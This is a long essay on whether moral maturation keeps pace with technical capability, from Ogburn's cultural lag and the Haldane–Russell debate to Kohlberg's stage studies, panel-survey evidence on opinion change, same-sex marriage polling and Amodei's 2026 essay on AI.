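# Can Technology Speed Up Moral Growth? The Pace of Technical and Ethical Development in Humans and Machines

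## The question and its first statements, 1922 to 1979

Sociologists and moral philosophers have long studied the relation between technical power and moral development, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have more recently taken it up. People keep finding ways to do more, but it is much less clear whether they also become better able to decide what they should do. For about a century, writers have warned that they do not, or not fast enough.

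"Means" are whatever widens what an agent can do, such as tools, technology, knowledge and resources. "Capability" is how much an agent, human or machine, can do with its means. "Moral maturation" is lasting improvement in an agent's moral judgement, motivation, range of concern and restraint. The warning, which this report calls the gap claim, is that capability grows faster than moral maturation and that this is dangerous.

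The gap claim raises three questions. Does technology advance moral maturation as a side effect of wealth, contact and knowledge? If it doesn't, can people develop technology for that purpose? Candidates include moral bioenhancement (drugs, brain stimulation or genetic change that improves moral motivation or conduct) and the AI moral adviser, an AI system that helps a person reach or act on moral judgements. And what follows if capability still stays ahead? Some philosophers propose a long reflection, a period in which humanity works out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps, because they fear value lock-in, a state in which one set of values becomes very hard to revise. A handoff, which gives AI systems the authority to make high-stakes decisions, is a much quicker response but has obvious dangers of its own.

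### Four drivers and a better car

People often mature morally in some respects but not in others. Suppose four guests leave a party, each with a car outside and each having drunk too much wine to drive. The first means well but has bad judgement, and believes that strong coffee has made him fit to drive. The second knows that he isn't fit and doesn't much care, which is a failure of motivation. The third refuses to take her friends home because she might hurt them, but her concern stops at her friends, and she sets off alone without a thought for the cyclists on the road. The fourth knows the danger, cares about everyone it affects and had promised herself a taxi, but she lacks the restraint to wait forty minutes for it in the rain, so she gets out her keys.

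If all four had better cars, deaths could fall without any change in the drivers themselves. Patrick Lin, a philosopher of technology, used almost this case in *Technological vs. Social Progress* (2016), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association (APA). Lin pointed out that modern cars save thousands of lives in accidents but do nothing to discourage drunk driving. A driver who expects to survive a crash may even take more chances.

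Moral progress is improvement in a society's norms, institutions and conduct, so fewer deaths, though good, are not moral progress in themselves. In *The Concept of Moral Progress*, Albersmeier (2022) distinguished actual, dispositional and "impactful" moral progress, and separated all three from mere ethical progress and from improvements in the state of the world that moral agents did nothing to bring about.

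"Moral change" is the neutral term, since a historian can establish that a country stopped duelling, or began to punish blasphemy, without settling whether it became better. Calling the change progress requires a standard, and standards differ. Albersmeier reviewed several. For Peter Singer, moral progress is above all the recognition that more beings deserve moral consideration. For Philip Kitcher, morality is a set of rules that keeps social order, and progress means that the rules do this better. A society that tightened its internal order by ignoring outsiders might therefore make progress by Kitcher's standard but not by Singer's. Philosophers also disagree about whether a gain in one area of morality still counts as progress when there is a loss in another.

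Respectful influence is changing what others think or do through reasons and offers that they can examine and refuse. Imposition is changing others' lives or values in ways that bypass their judgement or consent. A friend who argues with the fourth guest and offers her the sofa is influencing her respectfully, while one who hides her keys is imposing on her. Most people would approve of hiding the keys, so imposition is not always wrong, but it needs a justification that offering the sofa does not. The drunk driver also imposes a risk on every cyclist she passes, without their consent.

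### Ogburn and the late laws

The American sociologist William Fielding Ogburn gave the gap claim its first measurable form in 1922. He separated material culture (houses, factories, machines, raw materials) from what he called adaptive culture (the customs, laws, beliefs and institutions through which people adjust to material conditions). The two depend on each other but change at different speeds. When material culture changes first, people keep following rules made for the old conditions for a while. Ogburn called this delay cultural lag.

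He tested the idea on industrial accidents in the United States, using a procedure simple enough to repeat. The first step is to show that the old rule suited the old conditions, that it suits the new conditions less well, and that a newer rule suits them better. The second is to date the change in conditions and the change in the rule, and calculate the time between them.

Under handicraft production, accidents were few and the common law of negligence handled them tolerably well. If a loose bull gored a man, a court found who was at fault and made him pay. Machine industry caused many more injuries, and employers could defend themselves against workers who sued by arguing that the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been careless himself, or had been injured through a fellow worker's carelessness. Legislatures and judges later weakened these defences, but the results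 were poor. In samples from New York and Pennsylvania, between a quarter and a third of the families of married men killed at work received nothing. Workmen's compensation replaced the search for fault with an almost automatic payment based on the injury.

No state had a general compensation law in force before 1910. Five had one by the beginning of 1912, twenty-two by 1915 and forty-two of the forty-eight by the end of 1921. Ogburn dated the new rule to about 1915.

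Ogburn had to estimate the other date, since nobody had counted early accidents. The census of 1870 showed about 3.5 million men in manufacturing, mining, transport and trade. He took a death rate from 1913, adjusted it to those occupations, and estimated about one death per thousand men a year, or some 3,500 deaths in 1870. Injuries that disabled a man for four weeks or more were about thirty times as common as deaths, which added about 100,000 injuries. He thought the country already needed compensation laws even if the true rate was half that, and he dated the change in conditions to between 1850 and 1870. The lag was therefore about half a century. If the later rates held from 1870 to 1910, around 300,000 men died in industrial accidents over those forty years.

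Ogburn admitted that his arithmetic was rough, but a larger problem is that one of the two dates in his subtraction, when the laws *should* have changed, is a moral judgement. Someone who thought that workers accept the risks of their trade would find no lag. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the idea's later history, records that critics attacked it for this subjectivity. The idea survived anyway, because it let social scientists take sides on public questions while appearing to measure something, and it revived briefly with the arrival of atomic power.

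Ogburn's own material also complicates the idea that the law stood still while industry changed. The leading cases behind the fellow-worker defence date from 1837 in England and 1841 in the United States, early in the growth of industry, so the law adjusted to the machines fairly promptly, but in favour of their owners. Americans also had a better idea available to them, since Germany had a compensation system by 1884. Ogburn's causes of lag included legislatures that met only every two years, the strong attachment of groups to their customs, and the fact that one class often needs a reform that another would have to pay for. The last seems to be the important one here.

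Ogburn was more cautious about human nature than many who later borrowed from him. His book closes with the question of whether culture has moved so fast that it now conflicts with an unchanging biological nature, which Floyd Allport singled out as vital in a 1924 review titled *Social Change*. Ogburn accepted that people are probably much the same animals as in the last ice age, but he denied that they must therefore fit badly into a modern city, because people can also adapt culture to human nature.

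The compensation laws, for example, made accidents expensive, so managers began to prevent them without employers having to become kinder. The frequency of accidents across a group of iron and steel plants fell by about half between 1912 and 1917, though Ogburn did not credit the laws with all of the decline. If such cases are typical, better rules can close a good part of the gap even if individuals do not mature morally. But people would have to keep making new rules. In Ogburn's view, as the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* summarizes it, continual technical change produces new lags as people remove the old ones.

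### Haldane and Russell

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane (1923), in *Daedalus or Science and the Future*, thought that the pressure of new conditions would, to a large extent, bring about moral growth without anyone planning it. He knew science could also do harm. He opened the lecture, given in Cambridge, with a battle he had seen in 1915, in which the masses of black smoke looked like the real combatants and the few visible men like their servants. He granted that better transport and communication increase "man's powers for good and evil".

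Haldane expected a stable industrial society to take less time to build than the stable agricultural one, which had taken some thousands of years. He thought Europeans still mistook the morals of that agricultural society for eternal truths. Industrial society should develop faster, he argued, because injustice becomes harder to sustain as industries grow more dependent on each other. Once a stoppage in one trade can paralyse a dozen more, owners have a selfish reason to settle with their workers, and he imagined capitalists handing over key industries to the workforce just to have fewer strikes. He expected science to make industrial injustice as self-destructive as it was already making injustice between nations. Later in the lecture he even welcomed developments that leave people only a choice between moral progress and destruction. Such developments are risky, because some people may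 choose destruction and others may not choose in time.

Bertrand Russell replied to J. B. S. Haldane in *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924). His long experience of statesmen led him to expect that dominant groups would use science to increase their power. He argued that science mostly gives people more ability to satisfy their passions without changing those passions. He compared people to dogs, which overeat because they have inherited the insistent hunger that wolves need when food is hard to find. Humans, in his view, have likewise kept instincts of power and rivalry that they can now indulge on an industrial scale, with much worse results than overeating.

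Russell supported this with a short history. People had used the extra productivity from science first to support a larger population, then for comfort, and then for war. The telegraph and the railway had also centralised decisions. Ambassadors and provincial governors once had to act on their own judgement because orders took too long to arrive. Now a few prominent people could direct everyone else and send troops against those who disobeyed.

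In his conclusion, reprinted as *Must the Progress of Science Be a Boon to Mankind*, Russell argued that the collective passions of human beings are mainly evil, so for now anything that gives people more power to indulge them is bad. His one solid hope was that a single group, perhaps the United States, would dominate the world and gradually form an orderly world government. He half suspected that the collapse of civilisation might be preferable to this imposed peace.

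He also saw a problem with using science to change the passions themselves. If physiologists discovered how to make people kind, he argued, they would already have to be kind to use the discovery that way, since injecting ferocity into recruits would pay better. Any plan to build tools for moral improvement has to answer this objection, because the people who would fund, design and administer them are the same people whose maturity is in doubt.

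Haldane and Russell disagree about whether harm provokes correction before it does irreparable damage, and about who controls the correction. Ogburn's example of industrial accidents partly supports each of them. Industrial injury became intolerable and reform followed, almost everywhere within a decade once it had started, much as Haldane's mechanism would predict. But reform came only after half a century in which the courts largely sided with employers, which is Russell's point. The episode favours Haldane only because a society can survive 300,000 scattered deaths and learn from them, so it gives no reassurance about harms that would leave nobody able to pass reforms.

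### Soul, imagination, will and duty

Writers over the next half-century mostly agreed that something lags but disagreed about what. Keeping the four parts of moral maturation in mind helps when reading these writers.

The French philosopher Henri Bergson thought morality had fallen behind technology in how widely people cared about others. In *The Two Sources of Morality and Religion* (1932), he described tools as artificial organs. Machines driven by coal and oil had given humanity an enormous body, but its soul had not grown and was now too small to fill that body and too weak to steer it. Bergson argued that the body needed a larger soul, but he did not expect this to come from loyalty widening gradually from family to nation to humankind. He thought loyalty to a nation belongs to a closed morality, which social pressure maintains and which keeps people ready to fight enemies. An open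 morality, which includes everyone, differs in kind, and people acquire it when exceptional individuals attract them to it. Bergson also thought machines help make the larger soul possible, because people who struggle daily to eat have little chance to rise above material concerns.

The claim about exceptional individuals seems hard to test. The distinction between closed and open morality is more useful because it describes how a society can become more orderly, more cooperative and more dangerous to its neighbours at the same time.

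Günther Anders, a German philosopher writing in the early years of the hydrogen bomb, located the gap within the individual. In *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), he argued that human faculties have different limits. We can make things whose effects we cannot imagine, and we can imagine more than we can feel or answer for. A person can kill thousands, picture perhaps ten dead, and mourn or repent of one. Anders called this mismatch the Promethean gap. An engineer or a bomber pilot may sincerely hold the right principles and yet have no feeling that corresponds to the act, so teaching better principles would not help much. Anders instead recommended deliberately exercising the imagination to grasp the scale of what we can do, though he could only hope that this would work.

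Martin Luther King thought the missing part was will. He wrote in 1963 that scientific power had outrun spiritual power, leaving us with "guided missiles and misguided men" (quoted on the Blog of the APA). In his Nobel lecture of December 1964, he described a moral and spiritual lag and applied the idea to racial injustice, poverty and war. His treatment of poverty is the most original. King said that although poverty was old, the resources to end it were new, and people had too little will to use them. Most versions of the gap claim concern the harm people do with new powers. King added the good they fail to do, which also grows with their capabilities, since nobody can be blamed for failing to vaccinate before vaccines existed.

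In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Hans Jonas argued that traditional moral rules govern dealings between people who live near each other at about the same time, because for most of history human action reached no further. Modern technology has effects that accumulate across the planet and across generations, so he argued that duty must extend as far as power does. His new imperative was to act so that the effects of one's action are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. Jonas also saw that people's power to act exceeds their ability to predict the results, which gives them a duty to seek knowledge and a reason to be cautious by default. When the whole future of humanity is at stake, he wanted decision-makers to give the bad forecast more weight than the good one.

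That last rule works when acting is dangerous and abstaining is safe. It offers no guidance when abstaining is dangerous too, as it would be for a technology that might either cause a catastrophe or prevent one. The idea that duties grow with reach doesn't depend on the rule and is easier to defend. It also changes what maturity means, because an agent whose judgement, motives, concern and restraint stay the same may become less adequate over time as more comes to depend on them.

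### Two rates without a common unit

None of these writers showed that technology and morality grow at different rates, and taken literally the comparison makes no sense. Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, while the average score on a test of moral reasoning rises by two points a decade. Doublings and points have no common unit, so the two rates can't be compared directly. On a graph, the steeper line depends on the choice of scale. The curve for computing power becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and stretching the axis for test scores can make their line the steeper one. Percentages don't help either, because a test of moral reasoning has no natural zero from which to calculate them. Psychologists and survey researchers have measured rates of moral change since 1958, but each on a scale of its own.

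Anders came closest to measuring technical and moral development in a common unit. In his example, he counts how many people one person can kill, picture, and mourn. His numbers are rhetorical, though, and they describe one faculty of one person rather than the course of history.

Two restatements avoid the problem. One, which Ogburn had already found, is to measure delay. Years are a common unit, and evidence can support or undermine a claim such as "people changed the law fifty years after they changed the factories," once the parties agree on what an adequate law would have been. There are also general reasons to expect delay. Lin, in the Blog of the APA, observed that one inventor or company can release a technology without anyone's permission, whereas social reform in a democracy needs a coordinated majority. He added that technical knowledge persists in objects, while each generation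 has to learn wisdom again. He called these initial observations, admitted that he had not surveyed social progress, and allowed that the disconnect might be overstated.

The other restatement is about risk. Let *n* be the number of actors who could cause a catastrophe, and *p* the chance that any one of them does so in a given year, through malice or by mistake. If they act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is

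1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With five such actors and a *p* of one in a thousand, that comes to about 0.5 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the result rises as *n* grows.

| Actors able to cause a catastrophe | Yearly chance for each | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 39% |
| 500 | 1 in 2,000 | 22% |
| 500 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% |

In the third row, everyone has become twice as safe, which would be a remarkable moral achievement, but the world is still more than forty times as dangerous as it was with five actors. To keep the risk constant, *p* has to fall about as fast as *n* rises. This version of the gap claim can be true or false, and it does not assume that people are getting worse.

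Some capabilities, such as vaccines, locks, alarms and inspections, lower *p* or limit the damage, so an increase in capability isn't always dangerous. A world of immature agents with excellent locks might be safer than a world of fairly mature agents without locks. Moral maturation is one of several things that can keep the risk low, and anyone who argues that it is necessary needs to explain why the others won't be enough. Independence is also a generous assumption, since rivals who frighten each other can raise *p* for everyone at once.

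The total harm from a delay is roughly the number of years multiplied by the harm in each. Ogburn's estimate works out at about 7,500 deaths a year. Even if institutions adjust as quickly as they did then, the same lag does a hundred times as much harm if the harm per year is a hundred times greater. Where a single year can bring irreversible harm, the length of the lag hardly matters, and institutions have to adjust beforehand. Ogburn thought this possible only with a very high degree of planning, prediction and control.

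### Amodei's restatement, January 2026

The gap claim is now common among people who build AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a 20,000-word version of it, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). Amodei writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power", and that it is deeply unclear whether our social, political and technological systems have the maturity to wield it. He took the image of adolescence from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilisation how it survived the same stage.

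Unlike Russell or King, Amodei said fairly exactly which capability he meant. He described an AI system that surpasses Nobel laureates in most relevant fields, works on its own for days or weeks, runs in millions of copies and operates at ten to a hundred times human speed. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could be one to two years away, or considerably further. One to two years is alarmingly short compared with Ogburn's half-century, and it makes the essay's argument depend mostly on the forecast. Amodei based the forecast on a decade of steady improvement and on what he had seen inside his own company, where AI already wrote much of the code. Outsiders cannot easily check what he saw there, and he has a commercial interest in the subject. He also said plainly that AI might not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagined.

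Both restatements of the gap claim appear in Amodei's essay. The risk version is clearest where he worries that an obedient country of geniuses would work as mercenaries for terrorists, which amounts to a sudden rise in *n*. The delay version appears throughout his chapter on jobs, where he doubts that the labour market can adapt quickly enough and describes most of his remedies as ways to gain time.

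He also argued that AI is such "a glittering prize" that people find it very hard to impose any restraint on it. On this view the two speeds are not separate, because growing capability makes restraint harder by increasing what anyone who holds back gives up. Russell had seen something similar in the rivalry of nations over coal and oil. In January 2026 Amodei concluded that stopping or even substantially slowing the technology was untenable, which put him at odds with the calls to slow AI.

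Amodei never quite settles whether institutions or people need to mature. He begins with the maturity of systems, but near the end he says survival depends on our character and determination as a species, "our spirit and our soul", a phrase that could almost be Bergson's. If institutions are immature, the remedy is laws like those that eventually reached the steel mills, but laws will not be enough if people are immature. Most of his concrete proposals are institutional: judicious regulation, export controls on chips, better data on lost jobs, and progressive taxation. The chief exception is his request that those who profit most from AI be willing to give away their wealth and power.

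## From 1958: measuring how fast people and societies change morally

People and societies don't generally mature morally within Amodei's one to two years. Psychologists who have followed individuals, and survey researchers who have followed whole populations, usually find that change is slow, though American opinion on same-sex marriage moved much faster than anything else they have measured.

### Kohlberg's interviews

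The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget found that children's moral thinking changes between the ages of about ten and twelve. *Theories of Development* (Crain, 1985) explains that intellectual development continues until at least sixteen, so one might expect moral thinking to keep developing too. Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist, tested this in 1958 by interviewing a core sample of 72 boys about moral dilemmas. In the best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz cannot afford a drug that might save his dying wife, the chemist refuses to lower the price, and Heinz wonders whether to steal the drug.

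Kohlberg did not mind which answer a boy gave. He wanted the reasons, and he sorted them into six stages.

| Stage | What makes an act right | A typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It avoids punishment | Heinz will go to prison if he steals |
| 2 | It pays, or repays a favour | He needs his wife, and she would do it for him |
| 3 | Good people would approve | A loving husband would steal the drug |
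| 4 | It keeps society in order | The law means nothing if desperate people can ignore it |
| 5 | It respects rights and rules that people could freely agree on | A fair law would put a life before property |
| 6 | It follows principles that hold for everyone | Heinz would owe a stranger the same |

To score an interview, a trained reader separates the reasons the person gives, matches each one to examples in a manual, and multiplies the weighted average of the stages by 100. Someone who gives two-thirds of his reasons at Stage 3 and one-third at Stage 4 scores 333.

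Anne Colby, Kohlberg and two colleagues published the main evidence on speed in *A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment* (1983). They followed 58 boys, who were ten, thirteen or sixteen at the start, and interviewed them every three or four years for twenty years. The average rose from just under Stage 2 at age ten to between Stages 3 and 4 at thirty-six, a gain of less than two stages in twenty-six years. Most of the rise came before the mid-twenties. Nobody skipped a stage, and participants regressed in only about one in twenty pairs of consecutive interviews. Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, a textbook graph of the results, shows Stage 1 and 2 reasoning declining in early adolescence, Stage 3 rising and then declining, and Stage 4 growing steadily. Stage 5 also grew with age but stayed rare, and none of the men reached Stage 6.

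The sequence is neat partly because of how the manual defines the stages. In an earlier round of scoring, some of the young men had appeared to regress at university, and Kohlberg's group then revised the definitions. Later researchers have tested the order in other ways, with mixed results. In *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task* (2001), Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden asked 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian school pupils to sort typical statements by moral sophistication, and the participants' rankings matched Kohlberg's order. But Hofmann, Miller and Epstein found no clear ordering in *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, which used a written test of 234 people in three age groups. People seem to agree roughly on which reasons are more sophisticated, though this doesn't show that everyone goes through the stages in the same order.

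All 58 participants were male. Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that his scale therefore treats a male pattern of moral reasoning as universal. She thought women more often reason about care and particular relationships, and that scorers tend to put such reasons at Stage 3. Lawrence Walker reviewed the available scores in 1984 and found few differences between men and women, and fewer still when they had similar education and jobs. So the scale probably does not give women unfairly low scores. But Gilligan's other point still holds, because an interview about laws and rights won't detect much improvement in how well someone looks after people.

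Culture is a bigger problem for the upper stages. In 1985 John Snarey reviewed studies from 27 countries. Researchers had found the lower stages almost everywhere, but Stage 5 mostly in cities and among the middle class, and not in traditional villages. Perhaps village life gives people less practice with conflicts between strangers. Or perhaps the top of the scale just describes the political philosophy of liberal societies, in which case a villager at Stage 4 isn't immature.

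Jonathan Haidt questioned whether reasons are the right thing to measure. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), he argued that people usually reach a moral verdict by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards, as a lawyer does for a client. His interviewees often kept their verdict after they had run out of reasons for it. If Haidt is right, Kohlberg's boys may have become better at defending their moral verdicts over twenty years without getting much better at reaching them. That would still be worth something, since Haidt accepted that one person's reasons can shift another person's intuitions, but it would be a smaller achievement than moral maturation.

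### What teaching adds

Interviews take a long time to score. In the 1970s James Rest, another American psychologist, devised the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire that a whole class can complete in one sitting. After each dilemma, the test lists twelve considerations, such as whether the community should uphold its laws. People rate how much each one matters and then rank the top four. The main score is the percentage of ranking points that go to considerations from Stages 5 and 6. Recognising a good reason is easier than thinking of one, so people look more advanced on this test than in interviews. Researchers have since given the test to language models.

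In Rest's American samples, average scores were in the low 20s for pupils of about fourteen, the low 30s for older pupils and the low 40s for university students. Adults in general averaged about 40, and their years of education predicted their scores better than their age did. That suggests people don't mature in this respect just by living longer, and that teaching might help.

André Schlaefli, Rest and Stephen Thoma pooled 55 studies of deliberate attempts to teach moral judgement in *Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (1985). The programmes lasted from a few hours to a year, and the participants ranged from school pupils to adults. Group discussion of dilemmas raised scores by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, enough to move a participant from the 50th percentile to about the 66th. Programmes in psychological development, which encourage people to reflect on themselves and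 their relationships, did nearly as well. Courses in the humanities and social studies raised scores by only about 0.1 of a standard deviation, as did programmes shorter than three weeks. Programmes of roughly three to twelve weeks worked best, and longer ones did no better.

An effect of 0.4 in one term is respectable, since ordinary moral development takes years. But the people who gained most had practised on dilemmas much like those in the test, and a gain measured right after a course may not last. Adults gained more than adolescents, though adults who sign up for such a course may be unusually willing to change. Later meta-analyses of ethics courses have not settled the size of the effect, because teachers measure success in many ways, from noticing a moral issue to judging it soundly. Still, 0.4 is a fair benchmark for any new tool, including an AI moral adviser, because a few weeks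 of classroom discussion can already achieve it.

Better judgement also has to affect what people do. Augusto Blasi reviewed the research in 1980 and found that people who reasoned at higher stages tended to behave better, but the link was modest. Correlations in this field are typically between 0.2 and 0.3, so judgement accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in conduct. Even if a 0.3 correlation were entirely causal, a course that improved judgement by 0.4 of a standard deviation would improve conduct by only 0.3 × 0.4, or about 0.12 of a standard deviation.

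### How populations change their minds

A society's opinions can shift because people change their minds or because younger people who think differently replace those who die.

Replacement has a speed limit. Imagine a country where one sixtieth of the adults leave the population each year and the same number of young adults enter it. Of those entering, 80 per cent hold some view, against 20 per cent of those leaving. If nobody ever changes their mind, support rises each year by

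(80 − 20) ÷ 60 = 1 percentage point

Going from 20 to 80 per cent support would take sixty years, slightly longer than the lag Ogburn found in the compensation laws. Even if every newcomer held the view and nobody leaving did, support would rise by only 100 ÷ 60, or about 1.7 points, a year. If support rises faster than that for long, some people who used to disagree must have changed their minds.

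The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* reports that in 1972, 42 per cent of Americans wanted to ban communist books from public libraries, including 55 per cent of those born before 1928 but only 25 per cent of those aged 26 or younger. By 2019 only about a quarter of Americans favoured a ban, even though opinion within each of those birth cohorts had barely moved.

To find out how typical this is, researchers need to question the same people repeatedly. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that interviewed some of its participants three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. They compared two models. In the active updating model, a person who changes an answer has really moved and will tend to stay there. In the settled dispositions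 model, each person has a fixed baseline, and a different answer is a passing mood or a mistake. They tested the models by asking how well the first two answers predict the third:

expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant and β measures how predictable people's answers are. The important number is φ, which is 0.5 if people have settled dispositions, because the older answer is then as good a guide as the newer one. If people really update, the newer answer is the better guide and φ moves towards 1.

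One of their examples shows how little lasting change there was. They asked 2,259 people whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion, and 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If those changes had been noise, about half, or 129 people, would have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. The difference is evidence of lasting change in about 18 people, less than one per cent of the sample. This question showed more updating than three-quarters of the others.

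Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 items and found no evidence of updating on about 40 per cent of them. On most items, fewer than one per cent of people seemed to make a lasting change over two years, and the figure did not exceed five per cent on any item. Most opinions about gender, family and race appeared to settle before age eighteen. For some other opinions, such as whether most people can be trusted, signs of updating disappeared after age thirty.

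This evidence is strong, but it has a gap. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that if an event moves everyone the same distance in the same direction, the model includes the shift in α instead of counting it as updating. Opinion does drift within birth cohorts. Over the course of the General Social Survey, it became more liberal on about half of the attitudes studied and more conservative on about one in ten. Four years is also a short window. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used six long-running panels to reconcile the finding of stability with growing evidence that people change after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* still describes low rates of lasting change in adulthood as the field's general conclusion. So adults can change, but a society that wants to change quickly can't rely on them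 doing so on most moral questions.

### Same-sex marriage, 1996 to 2026

Support for same-sex marriage rose unusually fast. Since 1996, Gallup has asked Americans whether the law should recognise marriages between same-sex couples as valid, with the same rights as traditional marriages (Gallup, 2026).

| Period | Support at start and end | Change in points a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 1996 to May 2009 | 27% to 40% | +1.0 |
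| May 2009 to May 2015 | 40% to 60% | +3.3 |
| May 2015 to May 2022 | 60% to 71% | +1.6 |
| May 2023 to May 2026 | 71% to 65% | −2.0 |

The first period looks like the invented country, but from 2009 to 2015 support rose at twice the fastest rate that replacement could produce there. The figures are a little rough, because Gallup changed its wording from "homosexuals" to "same-sex couples" along the way and 2009 was a low point after 46 per cent in 2007. Starting from 2007 gives about 1.8 points a year, which is still just over the limit, and the real limit would be lower because young and old were never completely opposed.

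Other researchers reached the same conclusion with different methods. Rosenfeld (2017), in *Moving a Mountain*, compared hundreds of attitudes from two long-running American surveys and found that none had changed more, or more quickly, than support for same-sex marriage. In 1988 only 11.6 per cent of Americans supported it, and by 2016 59.2 per cent did. Over a slightly longer period, support for allowing a poor woman to have an abortion if she could not afford more children fell from 48.9 to 43.9 per cent. Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, also judged the change too rapid for cohort replacement alone to explain, and they followed the same people from 2008 to 2016 to test other causes. In Kiley and Vaisey's data, all six questions about gay rights showed updating. Support for legal marijuana rose in the same years, but mostly because new cohorts replaced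 old ones.

Rosenfeld attributes the unusually fast change in opinion on same-sex marriage partly to personal contact. Gay people came out in large numbers in the 1990s, and many Americans discovered that someone they already liked was gay. He argues that contact works less well against racial prejudice because people usually see a stranger's race before they know anything else about him. He also gives some credit to Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign, in which a leading politician openly promised to support gay rights. Opinion began to turn that year in every birth cohort, which generational replacement cannot explain. Kiley and Vaisey likewise stress that party leaders changed their position during the study period and that the issue was constantly in the news. They add that public attention is scarce, so only a few opinions can move this fast at once. Same-sex marriage is therefore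 a poor model for moral change in general, even though it shows that adults can change quickly.

The change has also partly reversed. The fall from 71 to 65 per cent is only just larger than chance might produce between two polls, since a poll of 1,001 people has a margin of error of four points. But Gallup's figure has slipped in each of the last three years, and *Support for LGBTQ Rights in 2026* (2026), from a separate polling organisation, PRRI, also reports a dip in support for LGBTQ rights since 2022, though most Americans still favour same-sex marriage. The Los Angeles Times' *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows* (2026) reports that Republicans account for most of Gallup's decline. Democrats and Republicans opposed same-sex marriage in similar proportions in 1988, according to ABC News' *How US adults' views on same-sex marriage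 have changed*, but by May 2026, 87 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans supported it.

Replacement should still be pushing support up. In 2026, 78 per cent of adults under 35 were in favour, against 52 per cent of those aged 55 and over. By the earlier formula, that gap should add (78 − 52) ÷ 60, or about 0.4 points a year. If the recent fall is real, enough people have changed their minds to outweigh that gain. Persuasion can evidently reverse the changes it produces, especially once an opinion becomes a mark of party loyalty. Change through replacement is slower but harder to undo. Gallup has suggested that support should start growing again in the coming decades if younger adults keep their views.

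Someone who, like Singer, judges moral progress by whether the circle of concern widens will see progress here and then a partial setback. Someone who thinks marriage is by nature between a man and a woman will see the reverse, but the two can still agree about how fast the changes happened.

### The decline that everyone sees

Most people think that morality is getting worse. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) collected 177 survey questions about whether other people had become more or less moral, which pollsters asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of the questions, a majority said that morality had declined, and respondents were about as likely to say so in 1949 as in 2019. Surveys in 59 other countries gave much the same result.

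If morality had been falling all that time, people's descriptions of their own day should have become gloomier. Mastroianni and Gilbert collected 107 survey questions about the present, such as whether people are mostly helpful or whether the respondent had recently let a stranger go ahead in a queue. Pollsters had repeated each one after at least ten years, and the surveys covered more than four million Americans between 1965 and 2020. The year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in the answers.

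Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two ordinary biases produce the illusion of moral decline. People notice and hear more bad news than good about strangers, so the present looks grim, and bad memories fade faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it did at the time. If so, the illusion should be weaker when people judge those they know well or years they can't remember. Participants thought that their own acquaintances had improved as individuals since 2005, and they saw no decline in the decades before their own birth. On average, they believed that the decline began at about the time they were born. Clearer Thinking's *Replication of a study from "The illusion of moral decline"* repeated the experiment about the years before birth and gave it full marks for replicability. These results fit the explanation but, as Mastroianni and Gilbert say, don't prove it.

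Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* questioned whether steady answers show steady morality. People may, for example, judge their neighbours by the standards of the day. If those standards slip along with conduct, "mostly helpful" could describe worse behaviour in 2020 than in 1965. This objection applies less to questions about specific acts, like the one about the queue, and most of the 107 questions were of that kind. But Mastroianni and Gilbert left out topics whose moral importance had changed over time or on which Americans disagreed, such as churchgoing. They measured everyday decency, not the decline of piety that some people mourn.

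The widespread feeling of moral decline is therefore poor evidence for the gap claim. The flat record of kindness is better evidence, since a population that was exactly as kind in 2020 as in 1965 but far more capable fits the claim quite well.

### Outside the questionnaire

Of the four parts of moral maturation, these methods measure judgement and some of the range of people's concern. They measure much less of motivation and restraint, because people can tell a pollster that others should be free to marry, or tell an interviewer that Heinz should respect the law, without giving anything up. A good test would record what people give up for their principles year after year, but nobody has run one for long enough to calculate a rate.

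Averages are also the wrong measure when only a handful of people could cause a catastrophe, because a random sample of a thousand adults will almost certainly miss them. The boys in Kohlberg's study had little power over anyone, so we cannot tell from their interviews whether a man who reasons at Stage 4 about a stolen drug would reason the same way if he commanded an army or ran a large company.

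Finally, pollsters can only track opinions they ask about. Kiley and Vaisey note that in 1972 more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Surveys also lack questions about views that haven't started to change yet. The General Social Survey first asked about same-sex marriage in 1988 and Gallup in 1996, so neither can show what Americans thought about it before then.

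## From the 1990s: historical studies of how inventions change morals

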